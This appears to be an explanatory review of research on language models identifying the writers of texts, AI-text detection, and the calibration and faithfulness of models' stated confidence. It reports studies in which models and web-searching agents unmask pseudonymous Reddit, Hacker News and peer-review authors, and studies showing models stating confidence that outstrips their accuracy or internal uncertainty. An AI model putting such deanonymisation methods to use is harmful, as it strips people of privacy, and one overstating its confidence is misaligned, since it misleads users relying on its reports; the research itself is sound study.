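A model's rating of its familiarity with the writer also strongly predicts whether it will name them correctly. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a person's name or username, asked it twice to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3, and averaged the ratings. Fable 5.2 was right in all five runs for 92.7% of comments by users it rated 3, and for 0.4% of comments by users it rated 0. On the ICML reviews, it named 76% of the reviewers it rated 3 and none of those it rated 0.

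Opus 5.5's familiarity rating separated the Reddit accounts the model could identify from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the number of posts and comments over the previous year. The rating also helped distinguish between accounts with similar activity. Depending on how active the accounts were, Opus 5.5 identified between 17% and 56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the rest.

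The researchers could obtain these ratings only because they knew who had written each text. But the ratings suggest how a model could produce a useful confidence without comparing candidates. It might generate a name from a passage, then give that name a high confidence because it has a lot of information about the person.

Bayes' rule requires comparing how likely the text would be under each possible writer. In the example of the three film critics, knowing B's work in detail helps estimate only one of the three likelihoods. Even if the review fits B's style perfectly, it could fit A's just as well.

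A model that favored familiar writers would still do well in this study, because the models mostly succeeded with such writers. It would fail on an obscure writer who resembles a well-known one. This may have happened with Piper's friend, since the model named better-known members of the same circle.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, however. A model will usually name someone it encountered in training, so many of its wrong guesses should also be familiar to it. Familiarity with the guessed name alone would therefore be unlikely to separate answers that are right 87% of the time from those that are right 7% of the time. In another experiment with 565 Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5 rated 385 as familiar but had identified only 166 of those from real comments. The text must have contributed something too, perhaps by pointing more strongly to one person than to others.

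To separate these explanations, a researcher could have the model rate how familiar it is with each name it guesses. If its confidence were still higher for right guesses than for wrong ones among equally familiar names, familiarity couldn't explain the difference.

Imitations would make an even harder test. In the experiment with 565 accounts, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 only each account's username and forum, had it write two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written them. For 45% of the 166 accounts that it knew and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the imitated user. High confidence in those answers would suggest that the stated probability measures resemblance to a known person and doesn't account enough for other possible writers.

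More reasoning mainly helped the models identify writers they rated as slightly familiar. Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit accounts it rated as a little familiar rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 38% at the highest. On very familiar accounts, its accuracy was 88% at the lowest setting and 89% at the highest. Desai and colleagues compare this to recalling facts, where reasoning helps more with rare facts than with common ones. The extra reasoning may therefore help the model retrieve a name without necessarily leading it to compare more candidates.

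We can't tell from the models' explanations how they reached a name. Piper called some of the reasons they gave her "absolute nonsense", including a claim that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed. The explanations in Desai and colleagues' study were more accurate. For four of the models, an automated check with web search found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 factual claims it assessed. But even when a fact about a reviewer is true, the model may not have used it to choose that reviewer.

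### Accepting or rejecting a match

A model can search the web as well as rely on its memory. Lermen and colleagues gave AI agents web access and summaries of 338 Hacker News users' activity, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agents had no list of candidates and could decline to answer. They named the right person 226 times and a wrong one 25 times, a precision of 90%. This result gives only one combination of precision and coverage, because researchers had no score they could use to make the agents more or less cautious.

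Their system for linking accounts avoids this problem by using GPT-5.2's confidence in each match, as in the LinkedIn experiment described earlier. It searches a fixed set of accounts, so it isn't open-set attribution, but it also has to decide whether to name anyone. In that experiment, lowering the required precision from 99% to 90% raised the share of people identified from 45.1% to 54.2%.

The same method found far fewer matches with less evidence. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's posts in Reddit's main film forum to the same people's posts in smaller film forums, using only the films each person had discussed. With 9,781 candidates, they identified 8.5% of users at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. At 90% precision, they identified 3.1% of users whose two sets of posts shared only one film and 48.1% of those whose posts shared ten or more.

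For a third dataset, which split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later period, the researchers ranked the proposed matches instead of asking for a numerical confidence. They showed GPT-5-mini two matches at a time, asked which was more plausible, and built the ranking from many such comparisons. The full system identified about a third of users at 99% precision. Such a ranking can work very well for choosing which matches to accept, even though it doesn't give any match a probability. In the film experiment, though, ranking did no better than GPT-5.2's written confidence.

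As the earlier example of one person in 100 showed, precision drops when few people have an account in the set. Lermen and colleagues give a general formula:

precision = *πT* ÷ (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Here *π* is the share of people who have a matching account. *T* is the share of those people for whom the system finds that account, and *M* is the share for whom it picks a wrong one. *F* is the share of people without a matching account for whom the system names an account anyway.

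They report that versions of their attack without the tournament still find at least 9% of the true matches at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 has a match. At 9%, *πT* is 0.000009, so the two error terms can add up to no more than 0.000001, and the system can wrongly name an account for at most about one in a million people without a match. But the researchers tested only about 5,000 such people, so they must have seen no false matches above the threshold. If the true rate were one in 5,000, a sample of that size would still contain no false matches more than a third of the time, and the precision would be about 4%. The sample is therefore far too small to establish 90% precision.

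### The rest of the distribution

Readers can learn little about the alternatives from a model's confidence in one name, even if that confidence is well calibrated. In one example from Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer of a paper on wellbeing and economic growth, with 27% confidence. It explained that one technical point narrowed the field to a few specialists, and that the spelling and phrasing ruled out most of the others.

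If the named reviewer was the most likely candidate, nobody else could have had more than 27%, so at least three other people must have shared the remaining 73%. It could have been split among just three people, at 27%, 27% and 19%, or spread evenly over 10,000. The entropy would be about 2 bits in the first case and 10.5 bits in the second. If the named reviewer was unavailable, three candidates would remain in the first case and 10,000 equally likely ones in the second.

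Researchers can still measure the calibration and discrimination of the single number, as Desai and colleagues did. But when the name is wrong, they can't calculate a log score over the candidates, because they don't know what probability the model gave the true author. They also can't remove a candidate and check whether the odds between the others stay the same, as Bayes' rule requires.

A full answer would also need to include some probability for people the model can't name. For Piper's friend, who had almost no public writing, the correct response was "someone I don't know". If the prompt forces a best guess, the model can express that answer only through low confidence, which could just as well mean that two famous writers seemed about equally likely. A better prompt would have the model list several names, with a percentage for each and another for everyone else.

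Asking the model repeatedly can turn up some of the names that a single answer leaves out. For 55.6% of the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was wrong every time but didn't always give the same wrong name. A researcher could collect those names, ask for a probability for each, and compare the probabilities with how often each name came up.

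## Judging whether the source is a person, an AI model or a character

Some texts were written by an AI model, so there is no human writer to name. Others are lines an author wrote for a character, and the task is to identify the speaker. Desai and colleagues tested models on AI sources with prompts much like the one they used for naming people. Researchers studying quotations and fictional dialogue mostly ask models for a name or a label.

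### Why a share is not a probability

Desai and colleagues had models judge separately whether a text's ideas and its prose came from a human or an AI, since a person can write up a model's ideas and a model can polish a person's draft. The models estimated the share of each that AI had produced, from 0 (all human) to 1 (all AI), and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as "AI".

Suppose a model estimates what share of a two-page essay a student wrote. The best estimate is 0.5 if the student certainly wrote one page and a chatbot wrote the other. It is also 0.5 if one of them certainly wrote both pages, and that writer is equally likely to be the student or the chatbot.

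| What the model believes | Expected share | Probability that AI wrote some of it | Probability that AI wrote all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page each, for certain | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| One writer, student or chatbot equally likely | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

A teacher deciding whether to accuse a student needs the probabilities of who wrote the text, and the share of the text written by AI doesn't provide them. The expected share equals the probability of AI authorship only if every text is written entirely by a person or entirely by AI.

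A model's estimate of how much AI contributed to a text may also reflect uncertainty about whether AI was involved at all. For a poem by a human writer, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the ideas an AI share of 0.05. It is hard to see how AI could have supplied only a twentieth of a short poem's ideas, so the number seems more likely to reflect a small doubt about whether the writer was human.

The ambiguity also affects the accuracy figures. Desai and colleagues' benchmarks label human text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all. In one dataset, the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. If a model correctly answered 0.02 for such a text, the researchers would count the answer as wrong because it is below the 0.5 cut-off.

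### Accuracy against trained detectors

Desai and colleagues compared general-purpose models with classifiers trained for this task, using 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1 and ProseLens detect AI prose, and IdeaLens detects AI ideas. The prose column below leaves out texts that express human ideas in AI prose, because Pangram defines AI editing differently. The false-positive column shows how often each system mistook the prose in 9,687 human-written English texts for AI prose.

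| System | Prose accuracy | False positives on prose | Ideas accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.0% | 0.01% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 0.10% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.0% | 0.10% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86.7% | 2.15% | 81.3% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 97.6% | 0.00% | – |
| ProseLens | 97.9% | 0.03% | – |
| IdeaLens | – | – | 87.1% |

The best general models match the trained detectors, but the table doesn't support a precise ranking. Carbon's 0.01% represents a single text. Only 50 documents have AI ideas in human prose, but they count for a quarter of the ideas average, so one more correct answer among them would raise that average by half a point. One of the researchers works for Pangram, a company with no obvious reason to welcome general models doing this well.

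The shares also rank texts well. Lowering Opus 5.5's cut-off for ideas from 0.5 until it flagged up to 1% of human texts would let it catch 99.4% of the texts with AI ideas, up from 93.1%. Many of the texts it missed at 0.5 must therefore have received higher shares than almost all the human texts. This ability to rank texts is called discrimination, and it doesn't mean that a share of 0.3 is a 30% probability.

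As with the matched accounts, the share of "AI" verdicts that are right depends on the base rate. Suppose 1% of the submissions to a magazine contain AI prose. In the benchmarks, Opus 5.5 caught 93.0% of the AI prose and wrongly flagged 0.10% of human texts. At those rates, about 90% of the submissions it flagged would contain AI prose. On news articles from November 2026, it flagged 77.1% of those Pangram labelled AI and 3.4% of those Pangram labelled human. At those rates, about 19% of flagged submissions would contain AI prose. Nobody could verify who wrote the articles, so some of the 3.4% may contain AI prose that Pangram missed.

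A date can legitimately affect the prior, because today's chatbots didn't exist in 2010. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a date in a text showed it was written before language models existed. When it made this argument about human drafts that AI had rewritten, it was right about the prose only 35.4% of the time. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on ideas or on prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt. So Opus may have used the date more to explain its verdicts than to reach them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did seem to rely on dates, because the same change switched 29 of its verdicts on ideas to AI.

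### Naming the AI model

Desai and colleagues tested whether models can tell which AI wrote a text. They collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs, then asked five models to name the lab, model family and exact version behind each text without a list of candidates.

| Model giving the answer | Right lab: Anthropic, Google or OpenAI text | Right lab: text from eight other labs | Right exact model, all texts |
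|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from the three oldest models, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The strongest models usually named an older model from the same lab instead. They had probably seen little text from the newest models in training.

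When one of the three large labs produced the text, Fable 5.2 named the right lab 99.8% of the time. But a reader who sees the answer "Anthropic" needs to know how often that answer is right. In this sample, "Anthropic" was right 51% of the time and "OpenAI" 39%, because Fable 5.2 also gave these names to many texts from the other eight labs, which supplied 62% of the sample.

The models also stated a confidence from 0 to 1, but one number covered the lab, the family and the version together. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed one story to Gemini 3 Flash with 40% confidence, explaining that formatting quirks pointed to Gemini but the version was a best guess. The 40% doesn't show how sure it was about Google. It could have put the probability of Google at 95%, of the Flash family given Google at 60%, and of version 3 given Flash at 70%, which multiply to about 40%. Asking for the three numbers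 separately would let a researcher score each one.

In their appendix, Desai and colleagues compare stated confidence with lab accuracy on 973 texts from the three large labs. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy for Opus 5.5 and Argon. Fable 5.2 made only two errors, too few to show a pattern. This is some evidence that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but it can't establish calibration, because the stated confidence was in the full identification and not just the lab. To be calibrated on texts from 2026 models, Fable 5.2's confidence in its exact answers would have had to average about 0.06%.

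### Familiar names or real resemblance

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The three models might have a strong prior on well-known names and fall back on them when they don't recognize a style. Or K3's writing might resemble Claude's, which would raise the likelihood of the text under Claude. Distillation, in which a lab trains its model on another model's outputs, could cause such a resemblance.

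Some of the evidence clearly indicates that models fall back on a default answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly every text, and DeepSeek never recognized its own lab's writing. When the three strongest models attributed texts by open models to Claude, their explanations usually cited few of the traits they considered distinctive of Claude.

K3 was an exception. All three models noted the same dry wit that they found in Claude's texts, and Opus 5.5 also noted endings that echo the opening. Deciding that Claude wrote a text isn't enough to make a model list Claude's traits, since Opus 5.5 also attributed 88% of texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude but cited far fewer of those traits for them. The researchers also ran a statistical analysis of style that didn't depend on the models' answers, and found the same shift towards Claude.

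Fable 5.2 named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, but for none by K3. A general preference for famous labs can't explain that drop, though unfamiliarity with K3's newer style might contribute.

This evidence makes a real resemblance likely for K3 and a fallback more likely for many other open models. It doesn't prove distillation, because training on web pages that contain Claude's writing could also make a model sound like Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distillation, but Anthropic is a competitor.

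A researcher could separate the prior from the likelihood more directly by telling the model that each of the 11 labs had written an equal share of the texts, then asking for a percentage for each lab. Claude's probability should fall sharply if the model had answered "Claude" mainly because of a prior on famous names, but should stay well above the others if it had answered that way because the text resembled Claude's writing.

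Early research was narrower, testing whether a model can recognize its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models could identify their own text and tended to favour it. In newer results from Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 recognized other labs' texts at least as well as its own lab's, naming the right lab for 99.3% of Claude's texts and all of those from OpenAI and Google.

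### Who said a quotation

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to attribute quotations by name, without giving them a list of candidates or asking how confident they were. The quotations may be in the models' training data, so a correct answer can come from remembering the quotation rather than recognizing a style.

One of the researchers' datasets has equal numbers of quotations by Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They matched authors across the four groups by the number of Google results for their names, because models do better on famous people. GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of the quotations. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group. The matching is imperfect, since the number of results for a name doesn't show how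 often a particular quotation appears online.

Berman and colleagues also asked the models to summarize the context of each quotation, without asking for its author. GPT-5.1 gave no name for 47.1% of quotations by White men and 63.9% of those by Black women. When the prompt included the right name among five retrieved quotations, GPT-5.1 omitted that name for only 3.6% of quotations by White men and 3.9% of those by Black women. In a second dataset, GPT-5.1 still omitted the supplied name more often for quotations by Asian authors (12.1%) than for those by White authors (4.2%).

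When a model doesn't name an author, the omission is hard to interpret as a probability. GPT-5.1 named more authors correctly than Kimi K2.5 when asked directly (26.7% against 22.5%), but fewer when asked only for the context (13.0% against 16.4%). Models therefore differ in how readily they name an author as well as in how many they can identify.

Gaps like these would also affect stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives 25% confidence to every answer and is right for 34% of quotations by White men and 22% of those by each of the other three groups. It is right 25% of the time overall, so a single calibration figure would make it look perfectly calibrated, even though it is underconfident about White men and overconfident about everyone else.

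### Which character is speaking

Research on fiction usually gives the system a list of possible speakers. *Improving Automatic Quotation Attribution in Literary Novels* (Vishnubhotla, Rudzicz and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into finding the characters, linking pronouns and other mentions to them, finding the quotations, and assigning a speaker to each. *Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (2024) cites an accuracy of about 63% for two earlier systems on a large collection of annotated novels.

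*Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2024) describes prompting Llama 3 to name the speaker of each numbered quotation in a passage in turn, given a list of the novel's characters. In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) reached 94.5% on 22 English novels with a specially trained text encoder that ran over 1,000 times faster than methods based on large language models.

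These results measure only how often a system picks the right label. The narrator often names the speaker, as in "said Elizabeth," so the results don't show how well the system recognizes a character's voice. A probability would be more informative for a line without such a tag, where the choice depends on who spoke last and how each character talks.

### Asking for a distribution over character types

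None of these studies asks what type of character a piece of dialogue reveals, or elicits a probability for every type. To test this, a researcher could have ten readers judge the main speaker in each of many scenes from plays, and then give a model this prompt with one scene:

> Ten readers each put the main speaker of this scene into exactly one type: schemer, confidant, fool or none of these. Across all the scenes, readers chose these types 20%, 30%, 10% and 40% of the time. If we pick one of the ten readers at random, how likely is it that this reader chose each type? Your four percentages must add up to 100.

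Suppose six readers chose "schemer", three "confidant" and one "fool". The researcher can calculate the log score for each reader's choice and average the ten results.

| Answer: schemer, confidant, fool, none | Average log score |
|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10%, 0% (the readers' own split) | 0.90 |
| 55%, 30%, 10%, 5% | 0.95 |
| 90%, 5%, 3%, 2% | 1.31 |
| 20%, 30%, 10%, 40% (the overall shares) | 1.56 |

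Lower scores are better. The bold answer picks the most popular type and scores better than an answer that ignores the scene, but it takes a large penalty because four of the ten readers chose another type. Using the readers' choices avoids the need to decide what type the character "really" is.

The words "exactly one type" prevent confusion between shares and probabilities. Without them, "60% schemer" might describe a mixed character who is mostly a schemer and partly a confidant. If an AI model plays an assigned persona in a transcript, the researcher could use that persona as the correct answer and wouldn't need readers, provided that the model kept to its role.

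## Stated confidence compared with accuracy, repeated answers and token probabilities

Most of the authorship experiments compared a model's answers only with the correct answers. For ordinary factual questions, researchers have also compared stated confidence with repeated answers and token probabilities, and tested how training affects each.

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced the term "verbalized probability". They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write a confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question. The training examples covered addition and subtraction, and the target confidence for each was GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. If GPT-3 got 30% of one type right, the target was 30% for every question of that type, including the easy ones.

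The stated probabilities did better than GPT-3's token probabilities on new questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, with a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.374. The token probabilities did better on multiplication and division questions, which have one right answer (0.104 against 0.155).

A model that can name ten suitable primes has to divide its token probability among them, even if it has full confidence in all ten. The same thing happens in attribution when any co-author counts as correct, as in Desai and colleagues' test on research papers. If a model names only a paper's four authors, each equally often, each name has a token probability of 25%, although every answer is right. A stated probability can be high for each correct answer, but this advantage disappears when a text has one author.

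Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, showed that some chat models could state fairly well-calibrated confidences without special training. They mainly compared these confidences with how often a model repeated the same answer, because token probabilities weren't available for many of the models. They asked each question ten times and used the share of runs that gave the most common answer as what they call the model's conditional probability.

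On trivia questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) was 0.078 for sampling frequency and 0.024 for stated confidence. On science questions, the two were close, at 0.219 and 0.201, but when GPT-4 gave four guesses with a probability for each, the ECE of its top guess fell to 0.056. Claude 1 did slightly worse on the science questions with a single stated confidence (0.265) than with sampling frequency (0.216).

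Asking for four guesses resembles asking for a distribution over authors, and asking for a distribution also lowered some models' confidence in Lee's experiment with the three exam answers. The four-guess format mainly corrected the level of GPT-4's confidence, but its score for how well that confidence identifies the answers worth keeping fell from 0.843 to 0.815 on the science questions.

According to Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a 2024 evaluation by Xiong and colleagues found that language models' stated confidence remained miscalibrated across different ways of asking for it.

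### Confidence that hardly moves with accuracy

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested six models on 4,326 short factual questions, first without answer options and then with the right answer shuffled among three wrong ones. Adding options resembles going from open-set to closed-set attribution. With options, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037 overall, and from 0.51 to 0.07 on questions whose answer was a person.

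We can estimate a model's average confidence from its accuracy and ECE. It is at most the sum of the two, and equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. The table gives this upper limit for four of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without options | ECE | Limit on confidence | Accuracy with options | ECE | Limit on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 0.450 | 80% | 73.4% | 0.037 | 77% |
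| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 0.612 | 82% | 65.4% | 0.165 | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 0.750 | 83% | 47.4% | 0.320 | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 0.810 | 86% | 44.0% | 0.361 | 80% |

Chhikara found mostly overconfidence, so the true averages were probably close to these limits. If so, the models' confidence stayed near 80% in both conditions, and calibration improved mainly because accuracy rose closer to that level. In that case, GPT-4o's low ECE with options is poor evidence that the options helped it estimate its own uncertainty.

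Similarly, in Gloire and Mitra's experiment with five candidate authors, Qwen's confidence in the author it ranked most likely hardly changed when the wrong candidates became harder to rule out.

### How training shapes the numbers

Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 can still state their confidence using a very narrow range of numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per maths question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence clustered at a few high values even for wrong answers.

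Earlier results from Lin and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 would write a percentage only if that exact number had appeared in its fine-tuning examples, which might explain why numbers repeat.

Training on human preferences could explain why chat models usually state high confidence. In this training, a separate reward model scores a chat model's replies, and the chat model learns to produce replies that score well. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, whatever the quality of the reply. Training on such scores could teach a chat model to write 95% instead of 60%.

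Rewards can also distort token probabilities. Suppose B wrote 60% of the reviews like the one in the prompt, A 33% and C 7%. Training to predict the next word uses the log score, which is best on average when the network gives the three names those probabilities. Reinforcement learning instead makes an answer more likely when it earns a reward. If the reward is for naming the right critic, always naming B earns the most on average. The training therefore pushes the token probability of "B" towards 100%, although B wrote only 60% of such reviews.

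Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make a similar argument and test it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They measured confidence from token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they rescaled the options' probabilities to sum to one and used the chosen option's share. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over seven tasks after different kinds of further training.

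| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Training on preferred answers | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| Supervised training on correct answers | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

Both reward-based methods lowered the ECE, and only training on preferred answers lowered the AUROC, although Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that the two methods "degraded confidence reliability". They attribute the lower ECEs to higher accuracy. Higher accuracy could explain most of the drop in ECE after reinforcement learning, which raised accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered the ECE by 2.8.

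Qwen3-4B had been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the results show that supervised training can improve its calibration, but not that reinforcement learning caused its original poor calibration. More direct evidence comes from Tian and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's token probabilities. Qwen3-4B's supervised training covered all seven test tasks, so the ECE of 0.034 may not hold for a new task such as attribution.

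In another experiment, Xie and colleagues had Qwen look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Qwen's original confidences were mostly extreme, with 25.0% below 0.1 and 69.4% at or above 0.9, although only 54% of all the answers were right. After supervised training, most confidences fell between those values, with only 1.6% below 0.1 and 16.5% at or above 0.9.

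Developers can also reward calibration directly. One method that Wang and colleagues tested gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence, so the expected reward is highest when the model states the true probability that its answer is right. But the model learns only from the numbers it writes during training.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on one kind of question and always writes either 95% or 60% as its confidence. In Wang and colleagues' simplified account of learning, the push towards 60% is proportional to the product of the two numbers' frequencies. If the model writes 60% in only 2% of its runs, the push is about a thirteenth as strong as if it wrote each number half the time, and if it never writes 60%, there is no push.

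The proposed solution, CalibSFT, adds supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers and its own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The training then uses equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model is also trained to give low and middling numbers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B's stated confidence.

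| Training | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then the same reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Wang and colleagues' test results show AUROC on maths rising from 0.719 to 0.824 with the calibration reward alone, although they conclude from their training curves that this reward didn't improve discrimination. Their evidence that confidence responds too little to difficulty is more convincing. After training with that reward, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths questions than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

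All the training questions were about maths. On the general tests, which include trivia and reading comprehension, the ECE was still 0.182 after both stages of training. Questions about authors are at least as different from maths as these tests are, so a model whose stated confidence is well calibrated on maths may still be poorly calibrated on them.

### Measuring faithfulness

These calibration errors don't show whether a stated number matches the model's own uncertainty. As Lin and colleagues observed, a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person without having the same beliefs. Researchers who measure faithfulness use this formula:

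faithfulness = 1 − |expressed confidence − intrinsic confidence|

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* applies it to each step of a model's written reasoning and averages the results. Expressed confidence here is how decisive a step sounds, which another model rates from 0 to 1. Suppose a model reasons about our film review in three steps, with the invented values below.

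| Step | Expressed | Intrinsic | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The reviewer has clearly read the novel." | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| "The dry ending might point to B." | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| "So B wrote the review." | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The average is 0.77, but the conclusion, which matters most to the user, is much less faithful than the steps before it.

The study estimates intrinsic confidence in three ways. The first combines token probabilities with the network's internal states, the second uses token probabilities alone, and the third samples ten continuations at each step and counts how many are consistent with what the model wrote. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, average faithfulness over five sets of questions was 0.73, 0.76 and 0.67 respectively. On a very hard set of expert questions, its estimated intrinsic confidence was 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, and the decisiveness of its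 wording averaged 0.55, but it was right only 11% of the time. Faithfully expressing any of these estimates of intrinsic confidence in words would have misled users badly on those questions.

Scores around 0.7 are hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model's intrinsic confidence were spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, wording with a constant decisiveness of 0.75 would score about 0.93, even though readers couldn't tell from it which steps were doubtful.

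The scale of the estimate based only on token probabilities is also partly arbitrary. The researchers average the negative log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, divide by 8, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. An average of 6 becomes 0.75. Dividing by 10 instead would give 0.60, which could change the faithfulness score by 0.15 with no change in the model.

The sampling estimate keeps the earlier steps fixed, so for questions about authorship, repeating the whole answer better measures how consistently the model picks the same author.

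All these scores depend on someone else's judgement of how decisive the wording sounds. A model might use "probably" differently from most people but still use it consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, the researchers averaged how often a model's repeated answers agreed with the sentences in which it had used that phrase.

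They then used these averages to predict the model's consistency in new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 for new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 for questions from other datasets. Someone who learned what GPT-5 means by "probably" from trivia questions therefore couldn't assume it means the same when GPT-5 names an author. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all corresponded to similar levels of consistency, so its choice of phrase conveyed little about how consistent it was.

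Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, partly because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Without that category, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

### Teaching Gemma to state a percentage

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to state in one answer the confidence that would otherwise be estimated from ten answers. Before training, Gemma gave close to the maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, though it was right on only 57.2%. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.554.

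For each of 2,000 training questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers from Gemma and counted how many were right. Cacioli then trained Gemma to state 5% confidence if none were right, 95% if all ten were, and intermediate values otherwise. Counting right answers requires an answer key, although Cacioli describes these targets as coming from the model's own sampling distribution instead of an outside source of correct answers. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, that answer's sampling frequency would be 100%, but the target confidence would be 5%. The training therefore taught Gemma to predict its success rate, which concerns calibration more than faithfulness.

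Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which Gemma's most common answer was right, so that Gemma wouldn't learn wrong answers. As a result, nearly all the targets were high. After training, the AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy to 49.6%, which met the preregistered criteria for stopping.

Cacioli then ran a second version, which wasn't part of the registered plan, with all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets scored 0.501, so practice in writing percentages can't explain the improvement. Gemma's accuracy still fell, to 49.7%.

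In the second version, Gemma almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers at 5% and 77.1% of those at 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Its stated confidence now helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but was far too extreme to use as a probability. On a multiple-choice exam not used in training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten repeated answers and treats the trained model as recovering about three-quarters of that signal. The comparison is misleading because the ten-answer score again counts how many answers were right. A user without the answer key could only count how often the answers agreed.

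The failed version and CalibSFT both suggest that a model can't learn when to state low confidence if almost all of its training examples have high confidence.

### Asking for the author or scoring the text

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to choose which of ten authors wrote an unsigned text, given one known text by each. The first asks the model directly. The second, their likelihood method, picks the author whose known text makes the unsigned text most probable. They tested each method 100 times on film reviews and 100 times on blogs.

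| Model and method | Film reviews | Blogs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base model, likelihood | 85% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat version, likelihood | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat version, direct question | 31% | 22% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct question | 34% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct question | 69% | 47% |

The fairest comparison is between the two methods on the chat version of Llama. Accuracy was 79% with likelihoods, which measure how well the model predicts a text, but 31% and 22% when the model was asked directly who wrote it. Guessing would give 10%. The model's likelihoods therefore contained much more information about the author than its direct answers did. This is the clearest evidence here that the two methods can give very different results.

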